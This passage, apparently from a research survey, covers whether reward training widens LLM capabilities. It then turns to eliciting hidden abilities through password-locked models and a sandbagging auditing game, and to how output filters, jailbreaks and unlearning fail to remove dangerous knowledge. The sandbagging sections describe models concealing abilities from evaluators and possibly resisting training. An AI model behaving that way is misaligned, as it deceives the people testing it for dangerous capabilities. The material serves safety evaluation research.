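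Decoding may account for part of the trained model's shortfall at large k. Both models used nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 with a temperature of 0.6, which excludes more continuations the more confident a model is. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's helped slightly, but the base model still led at large k. A weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably.

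For a developer choosing between selection and training, the most useful figure may be the gap between the base model's pass@256 and the trained model's pass@1. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and the gap stayed above 40 points for all of them. A perfect checker choosing among 256 of the base model's outputs would have beaten a single answer from any of the trained models by that margin.

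Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, repeated the test on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, with 30 mathematics problems. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, but pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of one problem (19 solved instead of 20) that proves nothing by itself. The trained model also solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed to solve, which is more informative. If training had made more than about a quarter of such problems solvable, the trained model would probably have solved at least one of the ten.

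Verma cancelled a planned longer run because of this result, but calls it decisive only for that set-up. The experiment did not test ProRL, which trains for many more steps on varied tasks and periodically resets the reference model.

Verma also measured where training had changed the model's predictions, by scoring the same 2,048 tokens before and after training. The half of the tokens where the base model was most uncertain accounted for 99.8% of the change, and the most uncertain 5% accounted for half of it. Training had mostly resolved uncertainty in the base model's predictions, as one would expect from reweighting.

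### Agents that search

A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it. An agent with a search tool, by contrast, can learn facts as it works, and it may need one fact to search for the next. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, it must first find out who the director is. An agent limited to one search per attempt has to supply any other facts it needs from memory, however many attempts it gets.

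Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measure PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each is limited to T rounds of tool use. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions. One learned by GRPO, with a reward for the exact answer. The other learned by imitating 200 expert runs, which the researchers built from the dataset's notes on which paragraphs contain the answer. The table shows how many of 100 test problems of each kind the models solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of search where search was available.

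| Kind of problem | Base | Reward-trained | Supervised | Gained and lost by reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 89 | 3 and 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 | 5 and 1 |
| Two searches, the second dependent on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 | 5 and 1 |

On the dependent searches, the curves showed the opposite pattern to those of Yue and colleagues. The base model was slightly ahead at k = 1 (36.3% against 33.5%), but the reward-trained model overtook it near k = 4, and its lead grew as k increased.

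The counts are small and noisy. The model gained three mathematics problems and lost three, although neither the training data nor the tool was related to them. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gained and two lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur 4% of the time. The evidence for a difference between the two training methods is stronger. On dependent searches, the reward-trained model solved nine questions that the supervised model missed, and missed one that the supervised model solved. With even odds, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

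Sampling at k = 64 is also far from unlimited. If the base model gets a question right 1% of the time, it will fail all 64 attempts more than half the time, so the five gained questions may well have been within its reach. Zhai and colleagues formally define a model's capability boundary as everything it would ever solve under unlimited sampling, but they measured the boundary at 64 attempts. Under the formal definition, the boundary of a softmax model without truncation already includes practically every question with a short answer, so no training could expand it.

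The paper explains the result as reweighting. In 64 attempts at a question, the base model tried 40 different sequences of searches on average, the reward-trained model 46 and the supervised model 15. Reward training seems to have shifted probability towards search plans that led to correct answers, while supervised training replaced the model's variety with a few expert-like plans.

*KARL* (Databricks AI Research, 2026) reports much larger gains. Databricks trained search agents from the open model GLM 4.5 Air. One agent learned to write reports from biomedical abstracts over three rounds of training, each starting from the previous round's model, and its average score rose from 66.0 to 85.0. On average, a single attempt by the final agent scored as well as the best of eight attempts by the base model, and the best of two attempts by the final agent beat the base model's best of sixteen.

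A second agent was trained to find the one entity that meets several conditions, using only questions that the base model solved in some of 16 attempts. After training, the agent found the answer at least once for 37.2% of the questions that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, although it had not trained on any of them.

*KARL* presents this as direct evidence that training expanded the model's capabilities, but 16 attempts are too few to show that. Failing all of them is compatible with a success rate as high as 17%. If the model's success rate on a question is 2%, it will fail all 16 attempts 72% of the time, and multiplying the odds of success by ten cuts that to 5%. The untrained model would also have answered some of the questions correctly if given another 16 attempts. The result is better evidence of transfer, since practice on some questions improved the answers to others,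 which selecting among attempts at a single question cannot do.

In *KARL*, an agent has to summarise its record of a search when the record becomes too long. One experiment compared the effect of training on searching and on summarising. When the base model did both, accuracy was 0.44. Using the trained agent only for the summaries raised accuracy to 0.54, and using it only for the searching raised it to 0.46. When the trained agent did both, accuracy was 0.57. Most of the gain therefore came from learning what to keep in the summaries, a skill that nobody had scored separately.

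### Changing the objective

The losses at large k may come partly from what reward training maximises. Ordinary training maximises the average success probability p, so each problem contributes the gradient ∇p. *Maximum likelihood* training would maximise ln p instead, which divides each problem's gradient by p and so gives hard problems more weight. The logarithm can be written as

ln p = −[ (1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + … ].

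If p is the probability that one attempt succeeds, then pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is 1−(1−p)ᵏ. Expanding ln p in powers of 1−p therefore gives its gradient as the gradient of pass@1, plus half that of pass@2, plus a third that of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary reward training keeps only the first term. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, which keeps roughly as many terms as there are attempts per problem. It only requires dividing the summed gradient by the number of successful attempts instead of the total number.

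A problem the model solves 1% of the time gets a weight of 1 in ordinary training, about 10 in GRPO, about 15 in MaxRL with 16 attempts, and 100 under the full logarithm. GRPO also gives a weight of about 10 to a problem the model solves 99% of the time, compared with about 1 under the full logarithm. The paper suggests that this extra weight on easy problems contributes to the loss of coverage.

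In tests with two Qwen3 models on four mathematics benchmarks, training with MaxRL raised pass@k above the base model's in seven of eight cases, while training with GRPO lowered it at large k. With a perfect checker to select the answer, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to match the GRPO models. Rewarding correct answers therefore does not inherently cause the decline that Yue and colleagues found.

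The objective also affects what prolonged training does. The same paper reports training a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K for up to 50 epochs. GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about ten epochs, and its pass@k fell far below the base model's. MaxRL improved more slowly, but it overtook GRPO after about thirty epochs and was still improving at the end, with pass@k above the base model's for much of the run. One long run therefore does not show whether long training in general widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

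The word "sharpening", often used to describe reward training, has two meanings. In the pass@k debate it means moving probability towards the base model's correct answers, which requires a way to check them. It can also mean moving probability towards whatever the base model already finds likely, for example by raising its probabilities to a power greater than 1. This needs no checker, but it can make correct answers less likely. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, squaring both and rescaling them to sum to 1 lowers the right answer's probability to 0.31.

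*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared rewarding a model for answers that the base model found likely with rewarding it for correct answers, using the same training procedure. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started at 58.3%. Rewarding likely answers raised accuracy to 63.5% at best, after which it collapsed to 19.6%. The objective caused the collapse because each additional token lowers a response's total probability, so the model learned to write ever shorter answers. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy to 66.9% without a collapse.

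On harder competitions, training a 4-billion-parameter model with rewards for correct answers raised both pass@1 and pass@k. Power sampling, which draws from the sharpened distribution without training, left pass@k close to the base model's. So a checker's verdicts contain information that the model's confidence lacks. This is consistent with the claim by Yue and colleagues, which was about reweighting with a checker.

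### Problems on which every attempt fails

Neither GRPO nor MaxRL gets a reward signal from a problem if every attempt in a group fails. With eight attempts per group, a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries would succeed in about one group in 1,250.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, supplement reinforcement learning with a few worked solutions from a teacher. They first have the model attempt each training problem up to 256 times and record how many attempts it needs. Then they choose ten problems that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it fails to solve in 256, and train it to imitate the teacher's solutions to all twenty. Next, they train it with ordinary GRPO on problems from a range of difficulties where it still sometimes succeeds. They repeat the cycle three times.

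Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three mathematics benchmarks, this curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. The base models left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts at each, counting a problem once for every model that failed it. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that their base models had solved, a net gain of 188. Chance affects both the gains and the losses, because a model with a success rate near 1 in 256 on a problem can solve it in one batch of attempts and fail in the next, but chance would not produce so many more gains than losses.

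The average for ordinary reward training combines large gains and large losses in pass@256. The training raised Qwen3-8B's score on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did, and lowered a Llama model's score on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%.

The low starting scores are a reason for caution. A model that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1 solved 78.2% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, whereas the smaller Qwen2.5-3B solved 87.5% within 16 in experiments by Mittal and colleagues. Something in the set-up, perhaps a limit on output length, seems to have lowered the base models' scores, and some of the gain may come from learning to work within that constraint. The main comparison also changes both the teacher's solutions and the choice of problems, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

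### Four regimes

Li and Liu argue that whether training elicits a behaviour or creates it depends on where that behaviour lies relative to the base model, not on whether the training is labelled "supervised" or "reinforcement". They distinguish four regimes according to that position.

In the covered regime, the model already produces the behaviour reliably and the training signal includes it, so demonstrations and rewards have much the same effect. In the tail regime, complete successes are rare but appear when many outputs are sampled, and training can make them more frequent. A fair test of reinforcement learning in the tail regime would compare it with supervised training on successes selected by a checker, not with training on ordinary demonstrations.

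In the barrier regime, complete successes almost never occur, so training needs something that preserves partial progress. In the unsupported regime, the base model gives the behaviour zero probability. Almost no behaviour strictly meets that definition for a softmax model, but some do in practice. For example, a model that has never seen a random 20-digit code has a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ of producing it, the same as its probability of success in the earlier twenty-step task. A checker could confirm each step of that task, but no partial guess at the code can be confirmed, so only someone who already knows the code can help.

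| Experiment | Nearest regime | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, mathematics and code | Tail | Base models solve nearly all the same problems within a few hundred attempts |
| Verma | Tail | No gains on the ten problems that the base model failed to solve |
| Zhai and colleagues, independent searches | Covered | Demonstrations and rewards gave similar small gains |
| Zhai and colleagues, dependent searches | Tail, close to a barrier | The steps depend on each other, but the base model already solves 77 of 100 |
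| *KARL* | Tail, perhaps some barriers | Sixteen attempts cannot tell the two apart |
| *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* | Tail | The method learns only from problems with at least one success |
| Mittal and colleagues, task rewards | Tail | Rewards act on answers that the model itself samples |
| Cai and colleagues | Tail and probably barrier | Teacher solutions supply steps for problems unsolved in 256 attempts |

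None of these experiments clearly shows reward training reaching, unaided, behaviours that repeated sampling cannot, but it could plausibly do so by training on shorter tasks. In the twenty-step task, where the model gets each step right one time in ten, training on the full task alone would practically never produce a success to learn from. Tasks that need only three of the same steps succeed once in 1,000 attempts, which is often enough. If practice on those raises the success rate of every step to 95%, the model completes the twenty-step task 36% of the time without having trained on it. The base model could already do each step at least occasionally, so training only had to make those steps more likely for the model to complete a task that repeated sampling would practically never solve.

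The arithmetic holds only if the skills transfer from short tasks to long ones. The transfer to untrained questions in *KARL* makes this more credible, and the dependent searches of Zhai and colleagues are a two-step version of the same situation. Selection has an equivalent only if it is done step by step, with a scorer that can judge unfinished work.

### Signals from outside the model

A pass/fail verdict contains little information, especially on hard problems. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, each verdict provides about 0.011 bits on average, because nearly every verdict is "fail". A worked solution provides information at every token the model would not have predicted, so it can supply a step the model would practically never have sampled.

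Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k, while the reward-trained version of that base model showed no such advantage at large k. Demonstrations from a stronger model can evidently teach a weaker one behaviour that it could not reach within the sampling budget.

Imitation doesn't always widen what a model can do. Zhai and colleagues trained a model to imitate expert runs that came from annotations and followed a narrow pattern, and it solved fewer dependent questions than before. *KARL* also trained the base model on runs from two specialist agents. Combining several parallel attempts then raised this model's score from 69.1 to 75.3 on the specialists' tasks, but only from 59.4 to 59.6 on others, whereas the reward-trained agent improved on both. Verma's rule is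 to keep tasks that the teacher solves and the student does not, because the student has nothing to learn from tasks both solve and copies the teacher's mistakes on tasks both fail.

Tools and environments can also supply information that a model's weights lack. Zhai and colleagues found that every model scored near zero on the independent-search questions without the search tool, but rose to a plateau after one or two rounds of searching. Most of that jump required no training, because the retrieved paragraphs supplied the missing information. Giving a base model a search engine or a compiler therefore also extends what selecting among its outputs can achieve. Training on the resulting runs can carry some of the benefit over to later attempts, as it did when the *KARL* agent learned to summarise its searches.

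## Bringing out capabilities a model does not show

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, and a test that misses one makes the model look safer than it is. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have brought out latent abilities in numerous models, sometimes long after release. The simplest way to look for a latent ability is to select among samples from the unchanged model.

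### What sampling costs

Sampling about 3/p independent responses gives a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour of probability p at least once, because the chance of missing it every time is about e^(−3), or 5%. Seeing a one-in-a-hundred behaviour therefore takes about 300 samples, and a one-in-a-million behaviour takes about three million.

The scorer also has to recognise the behaviour, which gets harder as the behaviour gets rarer. Three million samples contain on average three cases of a one-in-a-million behaviour. If the scorer wrongly flags one response in a thousand, it also flags about 3,000 others, and every flagged response needs checking. A program can check code with little effort by running it against tests. For advice on a laboratory procedure, perhaps only an expert can tell a correct answer from one that is merely plausible.

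Sampling whole attempts becomes impractical when a task needs many unlikely steps in a row, like the earlier twenty-step task. Even with only ten steps, if the model gets each one right one time in ten, it needs about 10¹⁰ attempts on average to produce a fully correct one. If a scorer can judge each step, choosing at every step takes about 100 draws on average, and 155 draws are enough 95% of the time.

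The step scorer does not have to be very good. If it accepts every correct step and 1% of wrong ones, about 92% of the accepted steps are correct, and 42% of finished attempts are correct throughout. If it accepts 10% of wrong steps, only about one finished attempt in 600 is correct, and getting a correct one takes around 32,000 draws. That is still hundreds of thousands of times fewer than 10¹⁰, provided a final check can pick out the correct attempt.

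For such tasks, Li and Liu recommend working on several partial solutions at once or rewarding useful steps during training. But both methods require a way to judge unfinished work, which a tester often lacks.

Sampling also tests only the prompts the tester thought of, and a behaviour that is very rare after one prompt can be common after another. Researchers have therefore tried using training to bring out abilities that no known prompt brings out.

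### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For translating French words, asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not. A capability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know any prompt that works.

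Few natural cases of hidden capability are known. Greenblatt and colleagues cite one in which some models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated. To study the problem systematically, the researchers made models that answer well if the prompt contains a password and poorly if it doesn't. They can measure such a model's real ability by using the password, then test whether an elicitation method recovers that ability without it. If it doesn't, they know the method missed an ability the model has.

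Greenblatt and colleagues tested models of about 7 billion parameters on programming, competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. They suggest that a full written answer is more informative than a choice among options, and harder for the model to memorise.

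The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their own performance with the password, and adding demonstrations did not close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so the results may have understated what Claude 3 could do. The problem grows as models improve, because nobody can write a good demonstration of an ability beyond any human or existing model.

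Demonstrations in one area often restored performance in others. Training on one category of mathematics problem restored performance on the other categories, and training on mathematics carried over to programming and vice versa. This transfer occurred even when each area had its own password, although it was less consistent on MMLU.

When no demonstrations are available but someone can tell right answers from wrong ones, reinforcement learning is the natural alternative. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several methods, including one that sampled 640 answers per round, trained the model on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. It recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining errors, but did worse on mathematics, where the locked model's visible answers were rarely correct. Like selecting among outputs, this training needs enough samples to include a correct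 answer. By the 3/p rule, a round of 640 reliably includes one only if at least about one answer in 200 is correct. Starting with a few demonstrations of middling quality often helped, presumably because it made correct answers more common.

More recently, *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) similarly reported that reinforcement learning failed to bring out abilities in some purpose-built models, while supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored them.

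Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why natural cases may be harder. They deliberately trained the hidden ability, so it may be easier to bring out than one a model picked up incidentally. A real model's visible behaviour may also give reinforcement learning even less to reinforce. In a toy task, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards, though still only a few.

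### The auditing game

In those experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, in which the auditors did not know. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team tried to work out which were sandbagging, or concealing their abilities in evaluations. Two models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging, and each had a password that let the referee confirm it. Cedar underperformed on many evaluations, and Oak only on a set of hacking puzzles called Intercode CTF. The other three models were benign, though some had odd habits that made them look suspicious.

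In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of work, could not train the models, and relied mostly on prompting. It tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, some of them deliberately irrelevant, such as Bible verses, and looked for unusual jumps in performance. Some benign models gained more from these prompts than Cedar did, and different models responded to different prompts, so comparing the models with a trusted one was misleading. Prompting raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by 8 points, but the team had so many false alarms that this one correct signal helped little. The team classified one of the five models correctly.

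The second phase allowed training. For each model and evaluation, the blue team took one transcript of a stronger Claude model solving a problem that the tested model found hard. It fine-tuned the tested model on that transcript repeatedly and kept the version that scored best. Cedar's scores rose above the level its password unlocked, and the team identified it with confidence. The team ran out of time before training on the hacking puzzles, so it missed Oak and finished with two of the five models correct. After the game, the researchers gave Oak a single correct demonstration of a hacking puzzle, and its score on those puzzles rose by about 35 points.

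| Model | Demonstration from | Tested on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | Hacking puzzles | Hacking puzzles | About 35 |
| Oak | General reasoning | General reasoning | 7 |
| Oak | General reasoning | Hacking puzzles | 0 |
| Cedar | Graduate-level science | Hacking puzzles | 17 |
| Cedar | Graduate-level science | Tic-tac-toe | 41 |
| Baobab (benign) | Graduate-level science | Graduate-level science | 10 |
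| Llama-3.1-8B (benign) | General reasoning | General reasoning | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (benign) | Programming | General reasoning | 10 |

One correct demonstration of the right task restored full performance in both sandbagging models. Training on other tasks worked for Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but failed for Oak. Greenblatt and colleagues found wide transfer between tasks, but their models were also underperforming on the demonstrated tasks. Oak was sandbagging only on the hacking puzzles, so training it on a demonstration of general reasoning probably had no sandbagging to undo, even though it raised Oak's score on that task.

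Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not improve any model's evaluation scores either. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but most models scored worse. Earlier studies had succeeded with this method, often using training data much closer to the evaluations.

The demonstration should therefore come from the task being tested. This is easy for school mathematics but awkward for dangerous work, where the tester needs a correct example of what nobody wants the model to do. Taylor and colleagues add that for open-ended tasks such as research, a good example answer may not exist. A tester who can judge the results could use reinforcement learning instead. Otherwise, the tester would have to hope that training on checkable tasks carries over, and Oak shows how that can fail.

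The game and an easier trial round together involved only ten models and one blue team, and both Cedar and Oak came from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that decide to underperform through their own reasoning, because the latter might adapt to resist training.

### Teaching what the test claims to reveal

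Training on one demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 points, while its password raised the score by only 13. If the password brings out everything Oak could already do, training taught it the skills behind the other 22 points. If not, Oak already had abilities that the password did not bring out. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and the same uncertainty applies to any elicitation method that trains on correct answers.

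Whether a single training example revealed an ability or taught it matters less for a decision about release, because anyone who can fine-tune the model can easily get the ability either way. Relearning tests for removed capabilities rest on the same idea. But the distinction matters a great deal to an auditor checking whether a model was sandbagging, because the auditor treats a large gain as evidence that the model had the ability all along. The blue team kept accusing Baobab, a benign model, because of its 10-point gain.

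Benign models improve for several ordinary reasons. Many were probably scoring below their ability already. The game's rules allowed the red team's changes to lower a benign model's score on an evaluation by up to five points, and the models the red team started from may have been underperforming too. A demonstration can also show a model the expected answer format. If a model can answer 70% of questions but formats only half its answers correctly, it scores 35%, and one example that fixes the format doubles its score without teaching it anything about the subject.

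Keeping the best-scoring version also adds some luck to the measured score. Suppose ten versions of a model each have a true accuracy of 50% and take a 100-question test. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 58% on average. The real bias is smaller because versions from one training run make many of the same mistakes, but it inflates the gains of both benign and sandbagging models.

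The clearest case of teaching was tic-tac-toe, where one demonstration raised most models' scores to nearly 100%. The opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the demonstrated moves. Cedar's 41-point gain at tic-tac-toe could not have come from copying moves, because its demonstration was a science question.

### How much a few examples can teach

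Using very few examples limits how much a model can learn from the test. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this in bits. Show the model the training examples one at a time and record its loss on each just before training on it. Here the loss is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's own predictions, so an answer the model expected costs little. The excess description length is

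EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and L is the final model's average loss on new examples. It adds up how much worse the model predicted along the way than it does at the end. On random labels it is zero on average, since memorising them doesn't help with new examples.

Suppose two models start by guessing at yes/no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and both end at 0.1 bits. The first reaches that loss after two examples, so its EDL is 2 × 0.9, or 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its average excess loss is 0.45 bits and its EDL is 450 bits. Tests before and after training would show the same improvement in both models, but the second had to absorb 250 times as much information. The first very likely had the ability before training.

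Donoway and colleagues explain how under two bits can be enough by comparing it to picking one rule from a list. A model could reasonably answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which kind of reply the user wants. Choosing among a thousand ways of responding that the model already has takes about ten bits. A worked solution can easily supply that many, but the answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits if all four options seemed equally likely. This fits the finding that MMLU needed hundreds of examples while longer tasks needed one.

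*Bits That Count* (2026) reports the same pattern in actual language models. When training brings out an ability the model already has, a few bits in a single example can often produce much of the model's maximum performance.

However, training that supplies only a few bits can still teach a model something new. In tic-tac-toe, a player who moves first has nine squares to choose from, then at most seven, five and three, so it takes under ten bits to specify a winning sequence of moves. Ten bits are too few to teach chemistry, but they are enough to solve an evaluation that repeats the same situation. A low EDL is therefore good evidence of a latent ability only when the test questions are varied enough that no short trick would answer them.

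The measure also depends on the training procedure, so comparisons between models should hold that fixed. It averages over the test distribution, so a rule that lowers the loss by one bit on 1% of questions lowers the average by only about 0.01 bits. If a dangerous skill matters on only a few questions in a broad test, learning it would barely change the result. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, to keep format learning out of the result.

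### Small updates and no updates

Another way to limit what training can teach a model is to limit how much of the model it can change. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, brought an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K by training only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all. That is far too little to store the arithmetic and reading skills that the problems require, so those skills must have come from the base model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) finds that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap.

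Morris and colleagues managed this only with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance, perhaps because demonstrations also train the model to copy wording that doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. This is consistent with the password-locked results, because demonstrations work even when the model almost never succeeds on its own, while reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from but then needs only a much smaller change to the model.

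Another way to check whether training brings out a skill or teaches it is to train different models on the same examples. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting such solutions. If the solutions alone contained the skill, the smaller models should have gained more from them. This evidence is suggestive at best, because larger models may simply learn faster from the same examples.

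The cleanest evidence comes from methods that don't show the model worked answers. One such method is adding random noise to the model's weights, since the noise carries no information about any task. Taylor and colleagues tried this after the game and divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.04 where they weren't. Noise seemed to reduce the underperformance slightly, but the difference between the ratios was too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model.

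Editing a model's activations worked much better. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answered multiple-choice science questions well in an honest condition and badly in another. They ran the models on 40 questions in both conditions and averaged the difference in activations, which gave a single direction at each layer. Then, while a model was underperforming, they reset its activation along that direction at one layer to its usual value in the honest condition, without changing the weights.

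Recovery is the share of the accuracy gap between the two conditions that the edit closed. The edit restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery on new questions was 96%. Because the edit aims for the same value on every question, it cannot give the model information about which option is correct, so the knowledge must already have been there. The single-layer edit failed at every layer on one additional type of model.

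The method is limited as an auditing tool because finding the direction requires examples of the model answering both honestly and badly, and an auditor who suspects a hidden ability may have no examples of honest answers. If a correct demonstration of the task exists, the auditor can use it without such examples.

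## Removing dangerous capabilities

Once testers find a dangerous ability in a model, the developer can block the outputs that show it or try to remove it from the weights. Selection can only block outputs, because it does not change the weights. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, therefore describe output filters as controlling a deployed system's behaviour, not as removing anything the model has learned.

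### Where a filter is enough

Blocking can be enough when the developer hosts the model, because users get back only what passes the filter. The developer also sees every request, which can matter as much as the filter's accuracy. If a filter catches 99% of dangerous answers and attempts are independent, someone who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer closes the account after the third catch, the chance falls to 3%.

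This protection is imperfect. Determined people can open more accounts, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) points out that jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) that take little effort still defeat the classifiers on hosted models. But a developer who learns of a jailbreak can update the filter for every user at once. The developer may also want to keep the capability, because knowledge about viruses is useful for vaccine research as well as for attacks. In that case, the developer can lift the filter for vetted laboratories. These controls work only while nobody else has a copy of the weights.

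Releasing the weights ends that control. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filter, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as trivial to disable. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can open a closed model later but cannot recall the copies of an open one or see how people use them. One person who removes the safeguards can also pass the modified copy to many others, who then don't need the skill to remove them. For a released model, any lasting protection has to be in the weights and withstand further training.

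### What would count as removal

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that produce a model indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one retrained from scratch on the same training data minus the part to be forgotten. They object that many benchmarks only check whether a model fails to answer questions about the forgotten part. A model that refuses all such questions gets a perfect score, although a retrained model might still answer some of them from related knowledge.

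A dangerous capability rarely corresponds to a marked set of documents, so developers usually measure it with questions. They often use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions cover knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that is related to dangerous work but harmless in itself. The retrained model is still a useful baseline for relearning tests, because it shows how long it would take to learn the capability from scratch.

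Relearning tests, like elicitation with demonstrations, are hard to interpret because fine-tuning can teach a model new things as well as reveal what it already had. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a test by Deeb and Roger that largely avoids this problem. They make the model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tune it on 80% of them and test it on the other 20%. The two parts give as little information about each other as possible, so if accuracy on the 20% rises, the model must still have held those facts.

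Llama-3.1-8B originally scored 57.6% on WMDP's computer security questions. Xiao and colleagues applied RMU, a widely used unlearning method that pushes the network's activations in a random direction whenever the text concerns the unwanted subject. Accuracy fell to 28.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. After relearning, the model scored 54.6% on questions whose answers were not retaught. It had regained about nine tenths of the lost accuracy, so RMU had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it.

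### Matching a model that never learned the subject

Poor training targets could explain this failure. RMU makes a model respond strangely to the subject, whereas a model never trained on it would respond with ordinary ignorance. Lee and colleagues tested the ideal target by training a bilingual model to copy the outputs of an English-only "oracle". The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it, but a student trained from random weights on the same outputs had no such advantage.

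These models had only about 100 million parameters, but the result was the same in an arithmetic version, where the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division. In both versions, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the removed subject for 500 steps at each of several learning rates. They compared the models by their fastest recovery, since a slow recovery might only reflect a badly chosen learning rate.

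The bilingual model and the random student had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, and differed only in their starting weights. The loss depends only on outputs, so once these match the teacher's, it no longer drives changes in the weights, and whatever the bilingual model used to process Korean can remain. The random student started with no ability to process Korean and could not learn it from an oracle that also had none.

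This result limits what any training on outputs can guarantee. Reward training and best-of-n distillation also score only a model's outputs, so even if they reached their target distribution exactly, the model could still have a capability that a little fine-tuning would bring back. The result also matters for the standard Yoon and colleagues propose, which allows a model to be compared with a retrained one by either behaviour or parameters. If only behaviour were compared, the bilingual model would count as having unlearned Korean.

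The experiment is extreme in that Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training data. Dangerous material is a tiny part of any real corpus and may leave less behind.

### What unlearning leaves inside the network

Jain and colleagues described fine-tuning as a minimal "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath, a description quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Xiao and colleagues found a pattern in Llama-3.1-8B's activations that fits this description. They recorded the activations on text about the unwanted subject and split them into components, ordered by how much each one varied across the text. A few components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones made up the rest.

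Unlearning mainly changed the dominant components. Relearning then reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, but reversed the changes in minor components much less. A simplified theory in the same paper accounts for the difference. If a component has variance σ², the share of its change that T steps of relearning reverse is roughly

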